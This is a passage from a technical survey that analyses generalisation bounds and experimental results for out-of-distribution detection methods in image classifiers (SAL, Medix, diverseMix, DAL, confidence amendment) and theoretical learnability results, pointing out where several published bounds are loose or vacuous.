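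The theorem also requires $T$ to be below $0.9\,\tau_{\max}\min\{1,D/\pi\}$ and sets minimum sample sizes. Up to constants, $n$ must be at least $d/\pi^2$ and $m$ at least $d/(\pi^4(1-\pi))$, even in the favourable case where $D\ge\pi$. For the Wide ResNet at $\pi=0.1$, with all constants set to 1, that means 220 million labelled images and 24 billion wild inputs. Halving $\pi$ multiplies the required wild data by about 16. For WOODS, whose error has a factor of $1/\pi$, it would multiply the required wild data by about four.

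The counting step is more useful when we know the actual filtering errors. Let $\rho$ be the share of candidates that are actually ID. For any detector, the average losses on the candidates and on the true outliers differ by at most $L$ times the larger of $\rho$ and $\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}}$. We apply this bound once to the trained detector and once to the best one, so filtering adds at most twice this amount to the excess risk. Du and colleagues measured both filtering errors with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and Textures, a collection of texture photographs, as the outliers. The table adds $\rho$ and the resulting limit for $L=1$ to their measurements.

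| $\pi$ | Outliers missed | ID inputs selected | ID share of candidates, $\rho$ | Limit on added risk | FPR95 of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 37% | 3.1% | 48% | 0.97 | 5.77% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 3.7% | 32% | 0.64 | 5.73% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 4.5% | 19% | 0.44 | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.7% | 6% | 0.40 | 5.64% |

At $\pi=0.1$, the paper's own lemma would give 1.63 instead of 0.64. A detector that ignores its input has a total risk of 1, so 1.63 is useless and 0.64 is weak.

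The measured FPR95 hardly changes, even though nearly half of the candidates are ID images at $\pi=0.05$. The symmetry of the sigmoid loss, which WOODS also relies on, may explain this. If the ID images among the candidates were a random sample of ID data, they would only multiply the total risk by $1-\rho$ and add a constant, so the best detector would be the same as with perfect labels. Sampling errors would grow by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$, or 1.9 at $\rho=0.48$. The ID images that the filter selects by mistake have unusually large gradients, so they are not a random sample, but the measurements suggest that they harm the detector far less than the counting argument allows.

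### How well SAL detects outliers

The main experiment uses CIFAR-100 with $\pi=0.1$ and five outlier collections, each supplying both the wild and the test outliers. SAL's average FPR95 was 1.88%, against 7.80% for WOODS and 18.89% for outlier exposure. The 7.80% matches the figure Katz-Samuels and colleagues reported for WOODS-alt, a variant that detects outliers with a small extra network applied to the classifier's last-layer features. Nearly 90% of SAL's advantage over WOODS comes from Places365, a collection of scene photographs, on which SAL's FPR95 was 3.53% and WOODS's was 29.58%. SAL's classifier was slightly less accurate than WOODS's, at 73.7% against 75.2%.

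Filtering the data and training the detector both contribute. Replacing the filtering score with GradNorm, an earlier score based on gradient length, raised the average FPR95 to 23.84%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, using the filtering score itself as the detector gave 16.89%, while training a detector on the candidates gave 0.71%.

SAL also did better than WOODS when the outliers resembled the ID data. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, SAL's FPR95 was 24.51%, against 38.92% for WOODS. Du's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), includes a related method called HaloScope, which estimates which unlabelled answers from a language model are false and uses those estimates to train a truthfulness classifier.

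### Filtering with medians

*A Median Perspective on Unlabeled Data for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) keeps SAL's second stage but replaces its filter with Medix. Medix starts from the same gradients and summarises a set of them by the coordinate-wise median, the middle value for each parameter. A few extreme gradients can move a mean a long way but usually have little effect on a median.

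Suppose the wild data contain $M_{\text{in}}$ ID inputs and $M_{\text{out}}$ outliers. The ideal filter keeps the subset of size $M_{\text{in}}$ whose median gradient is closest to the reference gradient, and treats the remaining inputs as candidate outliers. Because $M_{\text{in}}$ is unknown and there are too many subsets to try, the practical algorithm is greedy. In each round, it computes how much closer removing each input on its own would bring the median to the reference, then removes the $k$ inputs with the largest effect. It stops when the distance hardly changes. The theorems cover only the ideal filter, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge.

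### An inlier bound that any filter satisfies

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the ideal filter satisfies

$$\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{in}}\le\frac{\pi+u}{1-\pi-u},\qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

For $\pi=0.1$, $m=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, $u$ is 0.006 and the bound is 0.12. The theorem itself states a slightly looser form, which gives 0.13.

The proof is a counting argument. The filter keeps exactly $M_{\text{in}}$ inputs, so the number of ID inputs it drops equals the number of outliers it keeps. That number is at most $M_{\text{out}}$, so $\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{in}}\le M_{\text{out}}/M_{\text{in}}$. The term $u$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for the random number of outliers in the sample.

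This argument depends only on the subset's size. With 45,000 ID inputs and 5,000 outliers, the worst possible filter keeps every outlier and drops 5,000 ID inputs, an error rate of 11.1%, which is still within the bound. A filter that keeps 45,000 inputs at random drops about 10% of the ID inputs, which is also within the bound. The theorem assumes that ID gradients rarely lie far from their mean, but the proof uses this only to show that the median of the kept set is close to the reference gradient. The bound is correct, but it does not show that filtering with medians is better than selecting at random.

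### When a median tolerates outliers

A second theorem bounds the share of outliers that the filter keeps. It assumes that the mean outlier gradient is at least $\Delta\sqrt d$ away from the reference and that the ID median is within $\epsilon\sqrt d$ of it, where $d$ is the number of gradient coordinates and $\epsilon<\Delta$. The parameter $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ measures how widely outlier gradients are spread. For $\pi\le\tfrac12$ and a large enough $m$,

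$$\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}}\le2d\,e^{-(\Delta-\epsilon)^2/(2\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}+\frac{2u}{\pi^2}+\frac{1-\pi}{2\pi}.$$

More data and greater separation shrink the first two terms but not the last. The last term is 4.5 at $\pi=0.1$ and makes the bound vacuous for every $\pi$ below one third. Random selection misses a share $1-\pi$ of the outliers on average, and the last term is at least that large when $\pi\le\tfrac12$. So this bound does not show that the median filter does better than random selection either.

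The last term comes from the median's robustness. Outliers can make up almost half of the kept set without moving its median far, so the set can be contaminated when its median is close to the reference. The ideal filter can even select a contaminated set over a clean one. Suppose there is a single parameter, the reference gradient is 0, five wild ID points have gradients of −1, −1, −1, 0 and 3, and one outlier has a gradient of 50. The median of the five ID gradients is −1. The ideal filter drops one of the −1s and keeps the outlier, because this moves the median to 0, the reference value.

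If a filter keeps exactly $M_{\text{in}}$ inputs, the ID share of the candidates equals the share of outliers missed. Filtering then adds at most $2L\,\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}}$ to the detector's risk, by the same counting step used for SAL. The bound on $\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}}$ is never below ½, so the resulting limit on the added risk is never below $L$, and a detector that ignores its input already achieves a total risk of 1.

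### Medix in experiments

Abbas and colleagues ran their main comparison at $\pi=0.5$, where outliers are much more common than in SAL's main comparison. On the same five collections, Medix averaged an FPR95 of 5.42% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and 0.80% with CIFAR-10, compared with 6.74% and 3.40% for WOODS. They chose $k$ and the stopping tolerance to maximise OOD performance, which would normally require labelled outliers.

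The Medix paper's tables do not include SAL. Du and colleagues tested SAL at $\pi=0.5$ with CIFAR-100 and Textures, using the same type of network, and its FPR95 was 5.64%, compared with 8.02% for Medix. The two papers' experiments may differ in other details. On ImageNet with Textures as the outliers, WOODS did better than Medix, with 5.43% against 7.53%.

The median filter works much better than selecting candidates by low classifier confidence. When Abbas and colleagues made this substitution and left the second stage unchanged, FPR95 with CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose from 0.06% to 24.18%.

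## When test outliers differ from training outliers: the diverseMix and DAL bounds

The guarantees for WOOD, WOODS, SAL and Medix cover only future outliers from the same source as the training outliers. They do not cover a detector trained with house numbers as outliers and then tested on photographs of textures. The general proof fails at the symmetrisation step, which swaps each training outlier with a ghost outlier. If the ghost outliers come from the test source, a swap changes the joint distribution of the two samples.

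The half of the proof that uses McDiarmid's inequality still works. Let $R_{\text{aux}}$ be the risk on the distribution of the $m$ training outliers and $R_{\text{test}}$ the risk on test outliers. Replacing one training outlier still changes the largest value of $R_{\text{test}}(f)-\hat R_{\text{aux}}(f)$ by at most $1/m$, so this value stays close to its mean. Adding and subtracting $R_{\text{aux}}(f)$ then gives, for every $f$ in the class and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

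$$R_{\text{test}}(f)\le\hat R_{\text{aux}}(f)+\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\big[R_{\text{test}}(g)-R_{\text{aux}}(g)\big]+2\,\mathfrak R_m(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The supremum is a distribution-shift term. More training data does not reduce it, and the training sample gives no information about its size, since the sample would look the same whatever the test outliers were. Impossibility theorems on learnability formalise this observation. If the two kinds of outlier do not overlap and the class contains a detector that rejects the training kind and accepts the test kind, the term is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

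Papers on outlier exposure therefore aim for a smaller shift term. The diverseMix bound considers only detectors that are optimal on the training distribution, and the DAL bound uses a distance between the two outlier distributions.

### The diverseMix bound

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, use a bound of this kind to argue that auxiliary outliers should be more varied. Let $P$ be the training distribution, a mixture of ID data and auxiliary outliers, and $Q$ the test distribution, a mixture of ID data and test outliers. Their densities are $p$ and $q$. A detector $h$ outputs 1 to reject an input and 0 to accept it, and $f$ is the correct decision. The disagreement between two detectors on $Q$ is

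$$d_Q(h,g)=\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\,|h(x)-g(x)|,$$

the share of inputs on which they decide differently, and $d_Q(h,f)$ is the error of $h$. Disagreement satisfies a triangle inequality, $d_Q(h,f)\le d_Q(h,g)+d_Q(g,f)$, because wherever $h$ and $f$ differ, $g$ has to differ from one of them.

Let $h_P$ and $h_Q$ be detectors in the class with the lowest error on $P$ and $Q$, respectively. The proof goes from the test error to the training error in four steps.

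1. By the triangle inequality, $d_Q(h,f)\le d_Q(h,h_Q)+d_Q(h_Q,f)$.
2. Moving the first term from $Q$ to $P$ costs at most $\int|q-p|\,|h-h_Q|\,dx$.
3. The triangle inequality splits this cost into $\int|q-p|\,|h-h_P|\,dx$ and a part that is at most $d_Q(h_P,h_Q)+d_P(h_P,h_Q)$.
4. Two more uses of the triangle inequality replace the disagreements on $P$ with errors on $P$.

The only term that now needs a sample is $d_P(h,f)$, the detector's error on the training distribution. McDiarmid's inequality and Rademacher complexity bound it in the usual way. Writing $\mathcal H_P$ for the set of all detectors with the lowest error on $P$, and $M$ for the number of training inputs, Theorem 1 of the paper states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

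$$d_Q(h,f)\le\hat d_P(h,f)+\underbrace{\int|q-p|\,|h-h_P|\,dx}_{\text{reducible error}}+\underbrace{\sup_{g\in\mathcal H_P}d_Q(g,h_Q)}_{\text{shift term}}+\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2M}}+\beta .$$

The constant $\beta$ collects the errors of the best detectors. In the paper it is four times the lowest achievable test error, so it is large when no detector in the class does well on the test distribution. The four steps actually give

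$$\beta=d_Q(h_Q,f)+2\,d_P(h_Q,f)+d_P(h_P,f).$$

To get from here to the paper's value, $h_Q$ must also be optimal on $P$, and the lowest training error must not exceed the lowest test error. The proof of the second condition omits the densities from its integrals. When they are included, the condition can fail if inputs on which the class has high error are more common in training than in testing.

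Yao and colleagues call the second term reducible because training brings $h$ close to an optimal detector, but the term can be large even when the training error is small. Suppose outliers make up half of both the training and test distributions, and one kind makes up 1% of the training outliers and 50% of the test outliers. A detector whose only mistake is to miss this kind has a training error of 0.005 and a reducible error of 0.245. The reducible error includes mistakes on kinds of outlier that are rare in training and common in the test, while the shift term covers kinds that are missing from training.

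### What the shift term measures

If some detector makes no errors on either distribution, then $\beta=0$ and $h_Q$ agrees with the correct decision on essentially all test inputs. The shift term is then the largest test error among detectors that make no errors on the training distribution. For any such detector, the theorem establishes little more than that its test error is at most this maximum, which is true by definition.

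The size of this worst error depends on the class. If the class contains every possible detector, one of them is right wherever training inputs can occur and accepts everything else. The shift term is then the share of test inputs that are outliers outside the region the auxiliary outliers cover. If half the test inputs are outliers and 40% of those lie outside the region, the term is 0.2.

A restricted class can do much better. One example is the class of rules "reject if $x$ exceeds $t$", with ID inputs below 1 and auxiliary outliers between 2 and 3. Every rule that separates the two perfectly has a threshold between 1 and 2, so it also rejects a test outlier at 5. The shift term for such outliers is therefore zero. The detector can extrapolate here because the class is small.

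Estimating the shift term requires data from deployment. If $h_Q$ is also optimal on $P$, unlabelled inputs from $Q$ are enough to bound the term from above, because measuring the disagreement between two detectors takes no labels. Computing this bound requires finding the two training-optimal detectors that disagree most, which is hard. Anyone with such inputs could also train on them directly, as WOODS does.

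### More varied outliers and a lower bound

In the paper, one set of outliers is more diverse than another if it contains all of the other's semantic classes and more. Let $\mathcal H_{\text{div}}$ be the set of detectors that are optimal on the more diverse training distribution. Yao and colleagues argue that a detector that does well on the larger set of outliers also does well on the smaller one, so $\mathcal H_{\text{div}}$ is contained in $\mathcal H_P$. A supremum over fewer detectors cannot be larger, so the shift term falls or stays the same. They conclude in Theorem 2 that the upper bound on the error is no higher with diverse outliers. In the proof, they treat the empirical and reducible errors as small and the complexity as unchanged.

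The theorem compares two upper bounds, so the detector with the smaller bound may still have the larger error. For example, a detector trained on a single kind of outlier might reject everything that looks unlike the ID data. Its test error would then be zero even if its shift term were 0.2, and training on more varied outliers could not improve it.

The containment can also fail. In another example with threshold rules, ID inputs make up half of every distribution, with 90% of them at 1 and 10% at 3. All auxiliary outliers are at 4, while the more diverse set has half its outliers at 4 and half at 2.

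| | Auxiliary outliers only | More diverse outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold on the training distribution | between 3 and 4 | between 1 and 2 |
| Training error | 0 | 0.05 |
| Test error, with 98% of test outliers at 4 and 2% at 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Shift term | 0 | 0.06 |

The additional outliers lie between the two groups of ID inputs, so no single threshold can separate them from both groups. Training catches these outliers by misclassifying the ID inputs at 3, which adds more errors than it removes when such outliers are rare in the test data. In this example, making the training outliers more varied increases both the test error and the shift term.

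### Universal approximation against small complexity

To rule out such cases, Yao and colleagues use a class of fully connected ReLU networks whose width is at most the number of input values plus four. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.) They cite a 2017 theorem by Lu and colleagues that networks of this width can approximate any integrable function arbitrarily closely. Some network therefore does almost perfectly on all kinds of data at once, and the sets of optimal detectors are nested, if we ignore the difference between approximating the best function and attaining it. The depth is not limited, since closer approximations may need more layers.

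Such a class can produce every pattern of decisions on any finite sample. For any distinct images and any pattern, some network is very close, on average, to the desired value in a small ball around each image. The network may be wrong at a few points, possibly at the images themselves, but shifting all inputs by the same small vector can avoid those points without changing the network's width.

The complexity of this class is therefore 0.5 at every sample size, which makes the bound in Theorem 1 vacuous. The assumption that makes the optimal detectors nested thus also makes the statistical part of the bound useless. It also rules out extrapolation, because the class now contains detectors that accept everything outside the region covered by the training data.

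The two parts of the argument are compatible under a different assumption, that a single detector in the class makes no errors on the ID data or on any of the outliers. The sets are then nested. A class of low complexity may contain such a detector, but this is a strong assumption about the data, and the paper's experiments give no evidence that it holds. Without it, Theorem 1 remains valid with the longer expression for $\beta$, but Theorem 2 does not.

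The printed complexity term, $\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)$, lacks the general theorem's factor of 2. The term is correct if the complexity is defined with a factor of $2/n$, as in Bartlett and Mendelson, but it is half the required size if the factor is $1/n$. Yao and colleagues cite Bartlett and Mendelson's general theorem for losses, but they print the smaller square-root term from the separate theorem for classifiers. That smaller term is also correct here.

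### Mixing outliers to make new ones

Collecting more kinds of outlier is expensive, so diverseMix makes them by blending pairs of auxiliary images into pixel-by-pixel weighted averages, $\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$. Yao and colleagues assume that a blend of two images from different classes belongs to neither class if $\lambda$ is far enough from 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the mixed set counts as more diverse, and Theorem 3 applies the previous theorem to it.

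This argument needs two more conditions. First, the blends must be OOD. If outliers lie on both sides of the ID data, the average of two of them can be an ID input, though this is unlikely for photographs, whose blends look like double exposures. Second, when the class contains every detector, the shift term falls only if test outliers occur in the region the blends newly cover. This condition is more restrictive because real test images are not double exposures, so the term may not change at all. That is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the bound does not rise.

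Yao and colleagues draw the weight $\lambda$ from a Beta distribution that depends on the current network. On average, the image that the network scores as more ID-like gets more weight, because the network has presumably not yet learned to tell such images from ID data. In the CIFAR experiments, two images with equal scores have an average weight of 0.5 each. If their scores differ by 10, the more ID-like image has an average weight of 0.73.

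The main experiments used a 101-layer DenseNet, with small crops of ImageNet photographs as auxiliary outliers and six other datasets for testing. Some ImageNet classes also occur in CIFAR, and the cropping is meant to make it unlikely that those objects remain visible. The best competing method was POEM, which selects informative outliers for training. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, average FPR95 fell from 2.54% for POEM to 1.92% for diverseMix, a relative reduction of 24.4%. With CIFAR-100 it fell from 15.14% to 8.51%, a relative reduction of 43.8%. The CIFAR-10 gain of 0.62 percentage points is close to the standard deviation of 0.56 between POEM's runs, while the CIFAR-100 gain of 6.63 points is far larger than the variation between runs.

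Comparing different ways of choosing the weights shows how much of the gain comes from mixing as such.

| Outliers used in training | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 5.43% | 16.30% |
| Blends with ordinary random weights | 4.00% | 12.56% |
| Blends with diverseMix weights | 1.92% | 8.51% |

Ordinary blending accounts for less than half of the improvement on each data set. The rest comes from adapting the weights to the network, which the theorems do not cover. CutMix, which also changes an image's content by pasting in part of another, either hardly helped or made detection worse. The results for colour jittering, which leaves the content unchanged, are contradictory. The main text gives an FPR95 of 8.83% for CIFAR-10, but the appendix gives 4.34%, which would be better than the result with the original images.

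The best evidence that variety matters comes from another experiment. Yao and colleagues cut the auxiliary set to a tenth of its size while keeping all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and performance stayed fairly stable. When they kept the smaller size and gradually reduced the number of classes to 100, every method performed much worse.

Some test outliers remain harder to detect than others even when the training outliers are varied. The diverseMix detectors for CIFAR-100 missed 0.01% of the resized images from LSUN, a scene collection, and 26.55% of the images from Places365. On a larger benchmark with 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data, diverseMix had a lower average FPR95 than outlier exposure (53.07% against 56.61%), but outlier exposure had a slightly lower FPR95 on outliers that resemble the ID data (59.12% against 59.81%).

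### DAL and the distance between outlier distributions

DAL (distributional-augmented OOD learning) comes from Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind WOOD. Both methods use the Wasserstein distance, but DAL measures it between distributions of inputs rather than between class probabilities, as WOOD does. Here $c(x,x')$ is the cost of moving an outlier from $x$ to $x'$, and $W(P_{\text{test}},P_{\text{aux}})$ is the distance between the test outliers and the auxiliary ones.

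If moving an input by one unit changes the outlier loss by at most $L$, the average loss changes by at most $L$ times the average distance moved. Therefore

$$R_{\text{test}}(f)\le R_{\text{aux}}(f)+L\,W(P_{\text{test}},P_{\text{aux}}).$$

This gives ordinary outlier exposure a guarantee whose shift term is $\alpha L\,W(P_{\text{test}},P_{\text{aux}})$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the outlier loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, the guarantee is useful only if the test outliers are close to the auxiliary outliers or the loss changes slowly.

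DAL tries to shrink the shift term by training on harder outliers. Around the auxiliary distribution it considers a Wasserstein ball, the set of all distributions $D$ within a distance $\rho$. The worst-case risk is

$$R_\rho(f)=\sup_{W(D,P_{\text{aux}})\le\rho}\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\,\ell_{\text{out}}(f,x),$$

and training minimises the sample version of $R_{\text{in}}(f)+\alpha R_\rho(f)$. Theorem 3 of the paper states that the resulting network $\hat f$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-4e^{-t}$,

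$$R_{\text{in}}(\hat f)+\alpha R_{\text{test}}(\hat f)\le\min_f\big[R_{\text{in}}(f)+\alpha R_\rho(f)\big]+\alpha L\max\{W(P_{\text{test}},P_{\text{aux}})-\rho,\,0\}+\varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the sampling error and depends on $t$.

The shift term vanishes if the radius $\rho$ is at least the distance $W$ to the test outliers. If the radius is smaller, the ball contains a mixture in which a share $\rho/W$ of the auxiliary outliers is replaced by test outliers. The proof compares the test distribution with this mixture, which is a distance $W-\rho$ away. For a non-negative loss, the same mixture gives the bound $R_{\text{test}}(f)\le(W/\rho)\,R_\rho(f)$, which does not require knowing $L$.

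The drawback of a larger radius is that the minimum in the bound rises, because the network has to do well on more distributions. Suppose $\alpha=1$, $L=0.1$ and the distance is 4, so outlier exposure has a shift term of 0.4. With $\rho=3$, DAL has a shift term of 0.1, and its minimum is at most 0.3 higher than for outlier exposure. DAL's total is therefore no higher, and it is lower if some network's loss rises more slowly than $L$ allows. With $\rho=6$, the shift term is zero, but the minimum could be up to 0.6 higher than for outlier exposure.

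The right radius $\rho$ depends on the unknown distance to the test outliers. Wang and colleagues chose $\rho$ from five values between 0.01 and 100, using validation data split off from the ID and auxiliary sets. These data contain no information about that distance.

### Searching for the worst outliers

Nobody can search through all the distributions in the ball. Wang and colleagues use a known duality theorem, which gives the worst-case risk on the sample as

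$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\sup_{x'}\big[\ell_{\text{out}}(f,x')-\gamma\,c(x',x'_j)\big]\Big\}.$$

There is now a separate search for each training outlier $x'_j$, which looks for a nearby input $x'$ with a high loss, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of distance between the two.

This form also makes the statistical analysis possible. If the loss lies between 0 and $C$, each supremum does too, and replacing one outlier changes the expression in braces by at most $C/m$ for every $\gamma$. The minimum over $\gamma$ therefore also changes by at most $C/m$, so the worst-case risk has the bounded differences that McDiarmid's inequality requires. Wang and colleagues apply the inequality only to the best network. For the bound over the whole class, they use a theorem from Sinha and colleagues (2018) with covering numbers instead of Rademacher complexity. They obtain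 $C$ by assuming bounded inputs and weights, so, unlike the corresponding limit in WOOD, it does not depend on the trained network.

The sampling error contains unspecified constants, so the bound has no definite numerical value. One of its terms grows like $1/\rho$, so the bound would grow without limit as the radius $\rho$ shrinks to zero and DAL turns into outlier exposure. A corollary removes the $1/\rho$ growth for smooth losses, but its complexity terms grow with the square root of the number of parameters, so they are as uninformative for a deep network as those in SAL's bound.

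The practical algorithm perturbs the features that the network computes from an outlier and leaves the image itself unchanged. For each training batch:

1. Add a tiny random perturbation to the features of every outlier.
2. Take ten gradient steps that increase the outlier loss minus $\gamma$ times the size of the perturbation, measured as the sum of its absolute values.
3. Raise $\gamma$ if the average perturbation is larger than $\rho$, and lower it if it is smaller.
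4. Update the network on the ID images and the perturbed outliers.

The theorem assumes the true supremum, but gradient steps may find only a local maximum, in which case training underestimates the worst-case risk. The theorem also assumes a single fixed distance, but the distance depends on the network's features, which change during training. Multiplying all features by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction the same, but the test outliers are then ten times as far away, so a radius of 10 covers much less.

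With a linear last layer and no limit on the perturbation, the exact maximum is the average outlier loss plus $\rho$ times the loss's steepest slope, which amounts to a penalty on steep last layers. The outlier loss is convex in the features, so the worst distribution moves a tiny fraction of the outliers extremely far in the direction where the loss rises fastest. (The loss is then unbounded, so the theorem would need a limit on the features.) Ten steps from a small starting perturbation are unlikely to find this extreme solution, and in practice they produce moderately harder versions of the outliers.

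### How well DAL detects outliers

Wang and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers and tested on five other collections. Compared with outlier exposure, DAL lowered average FPR95 from 4.67% to 2.68% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and from 43.14% to 29.68% with CIFAR-100. FPR95 also fell, from 29.40% to 25.45%, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100, which resembles it, as the outliers. When the gradient steps in the search were ten times their default size, training was prone to failure with $\rho=100$ but worked with $\rho=0.5$, which fits the trade-off in the theorem.

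These figures are not directly comparable with those for diverseMix because the two papers use different networks, auxiliary sets and test sets. For example, POEM's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 15.14% in the diverseMix paper and 34.77% in the DAL paper.

### Synthesising outliers from noise

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty*, propose confidence amendment, a method that needs no collected outliers. It changes random noise over 1,000 small steps until a trained classifier confidently assigns the result to a class. The method treats early images as OOD and late ones as ID. Because the classifier can be overconfident about early images, the method mixes the classifier's predicted probabilities with the uniform distribution, giving the classifier a weight of $(t/T)^a$ at step $t$ of $T$. A second network learns these amended probabilities, and its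 largest class probability is the ID score. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the version that uses no ID training images reached an average AUROC of 93.63% on eight OOD sets, compared with 92.64% for the best competing method of that kind.

The paper's generalisation bound assumes that the resulting ID-versus-OOD classifier makes no errors on the synthesised images and separates them with a margin. It measures complexity by the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions with a margin. The bound limits the error only on new images synthesised in the same way, so it has no shift term and does not cover real outliers. The proof treats all the images as independent, although each one is a slightly changed copy of the one before. It also replaces a sum of $T+1$ reciprocals with the reciprocal of the sum, which makes the main term at least a million times too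 small at $T=1{,}000$. With the sum restored and the margins bounded away from zero, the term depends on the number of initial noise images, apart from logarithms, so the 1,000 further images made from each one do not tighten the bound.

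## What no number of samples can guarantee: results on learnability

Outlier exposure, wild data and synthesised outliers all give a detector a sample of OOD inputs to learn from. Many detectors have no such sample, because their developers train a classifier only on ID data and compute a score from its outputs or features. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) work out when any algorithm could succeed without outliers. Their paper extends a 2022 conference paper.

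### Learning from ID data alone

Learnability is a property of a family, which is a set of pairs $(P_{\text{in}},P_{\text{out}})$ that might occur. The algorithm can make use of what all the pairs have in common, but it sees only $n$ ID points and does not know which pair they come from. For an OOD share $\pi$, the total risk of a detector is

$$R_\pi(f)=(1-\pi)R_{\text{in}}(f)+\pi R_{\text{out}}(f).$$

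OOD detection is learnable for a family and a function class $\mathcal F$ if one algorithm $A$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_S\big[R_\pi(A(S))\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R_\pi(f)\le\varepsilon_n$$

for every pair in the family and every $\pi$, with errors $\varepsilon_n$ that shrink to zero as $n$ grows. The definition only requires the algorithm to approach the best detector in the class, which may itself be poor. (Fang and colleagues also count mistakes in classifying ID inputs, which the examples below leave out.)

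In ordinary binary classification, the training data contain both classes, and any function class of finite VC dimension is learnable for all distributions at once. For OOD detection, Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires

$$\inf_f R_\pi(f)=(1-\pi)\inf_f R_{\text{in}}(f)+\pi\inf_f R_{\text{out}}(f)\qquad\text{for every }\pi .$$

The training data contain no outliers, so the algorithm's output cannot depend on $\pi$, and its expected risk plotted against $\pi$ is a straight line. If this line approaches the lowest possible risk at every $\pi$, the lowest possible risk must also be a straight line. This is equivalent to requiring that detectors can come arbitrarily close to the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk at the same time. For a family with a single pair, the condition is also sufficient for learnability.

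### The same training data, opposite decisions

The condition fails easily when ID inputs and outliers overlap. Suppose 20% of ID inputs and all outliers are at a point $x$. Rejecting $x$ gives a risk of $0.2(1-\pi)$ and accepting it gives a risk of $\pi$, so the lowest risk is the smaller of the two. It rises until $\pi=1/6$ and then falls, whereas the right-hand side of the condition is zero for every $\pi$. The best decision at $x$ is to accept if $\pi=0.1$ and reject if $\pi=0.5$, but the training data are the same in both cases.

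Knowing $\pi$ does not help if the location of the outliers is unknown. Fix $\pi=0.5$ and suppose that all outliers are at $x$ in case A, and at a point $y$ where no ID input ever occurs in case B. In case A, accepting $x$ adds 0.5 to the risk and rejecting it adds 0.1, so rejecting is better by 0.4. In case B, accepting $x$ is better by 0.1. The ID distribution is the same in both cases, so any algorithm trained only on ID samples rejects $x$ with the same probability $q$ in both. Its expected excess risk is at least $0.4(1-q)$ in case A and $0.1q$ in case B. The larger of these bounds is smallest at $q=0.8$, where both equal 0.08. Every such algorithm therefore has an expected excess risk of at least 0.08 in at least one of the two cases, for any number of ID samples.

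Fixing the rate of false alarms, as FPR95 does, removes the dependence on $\pi$ but leaves a similar conflict. Suppose 5% of ID inputs are at $x$ and another 5% at $x'$, and a detector may reject at most 5% of ID inputs. If all outliers are at one of these points, the best detector rejects only that point and catches every outlier. No detector can reject both points, so every algorithm misses at least half of the outliers, on average, for one of the two locations. Fang and colleagues prove a corresponding impossibility theorem for the AUROC.

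They also show that if the family contains all distributions, OOD detection is unlearnable for any class in which two detectors disagree about some input. When the share $\pi$ is unknown, one overlapping pair in the family rules out learnability for neural networks that only decide between ID and OOD.

### When ID inputs and outliers never overlap

Rejecting a point where ID inputs never occur is never a mistake, so an algorithm that knew $P_{\text{in}}$ could handle every non-overlapping $P_{\text{out}}$ by rejecting everything outside the ID region. But a finite sample does not reveal the exact region. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use this limitation to prove that learnability can fail even when the two distributions do not overlap.

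Suppose the ID inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that after training the algorithm accepts a random point in this interval with probability $p$. Its total risk is then at least $(1-\pi)(1-p)$. Some point $y$ is accepted with probability at least $p$. If we cut a narrow enough gap around $y$ out of the ID region and put all the outliers at $y$, the training sample almost certainly looks the same as before, so the algorithm still accepts $y$ with probability of about $p$ or more. Its total risk is now at least about $\pi p$. The larger of these two bounds is smallest at $p=1-\pi$, where both equal $\pi(1-\pi)$. At $\pi=0.1$ this is 0.09, hardly better than the risk of 0.1 from accepting everything.

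Restricting the detector to a simple function class doesn't help. The class of detectors that reject a single point and accept everything else has VC dimension 1, and for each of these distributions it contains a detector that makes no errors. On 10,000 distinct points, its Rademacher complexity is only 0.0001, compared with 0.008 for threshold rules. The general bound therefore guarantees a small gap on the ID sample, but the algorithm still cannot identify which point to reject.

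With an example of this kind, Garov and Chaudhuri disprove a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that a finite VC dimension is sufficient if, for each pair, some detector is nearly optimal on both ID inputs and outliers. (The class that Garov and Chaudhuri print also rejects an isolated point that carries a little ID probability, so its detectors are not quite perfect. Letting them accept that point repairs the argument.)

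Restricting the inputs to a finite set makes learning possible in principle. For a single ID class, Fang and colleagues assume that the function class contains a detector that accepts every input and, for each input, a detector that rejects it. Detection is then learnable for all non-overlapping pairs of ID and OOD distributions if and only if the function class contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. Such a class has a Rademacher complexity of 0.5 on any sample without repeated inputs, which makes the Rademacher bound vacuous.

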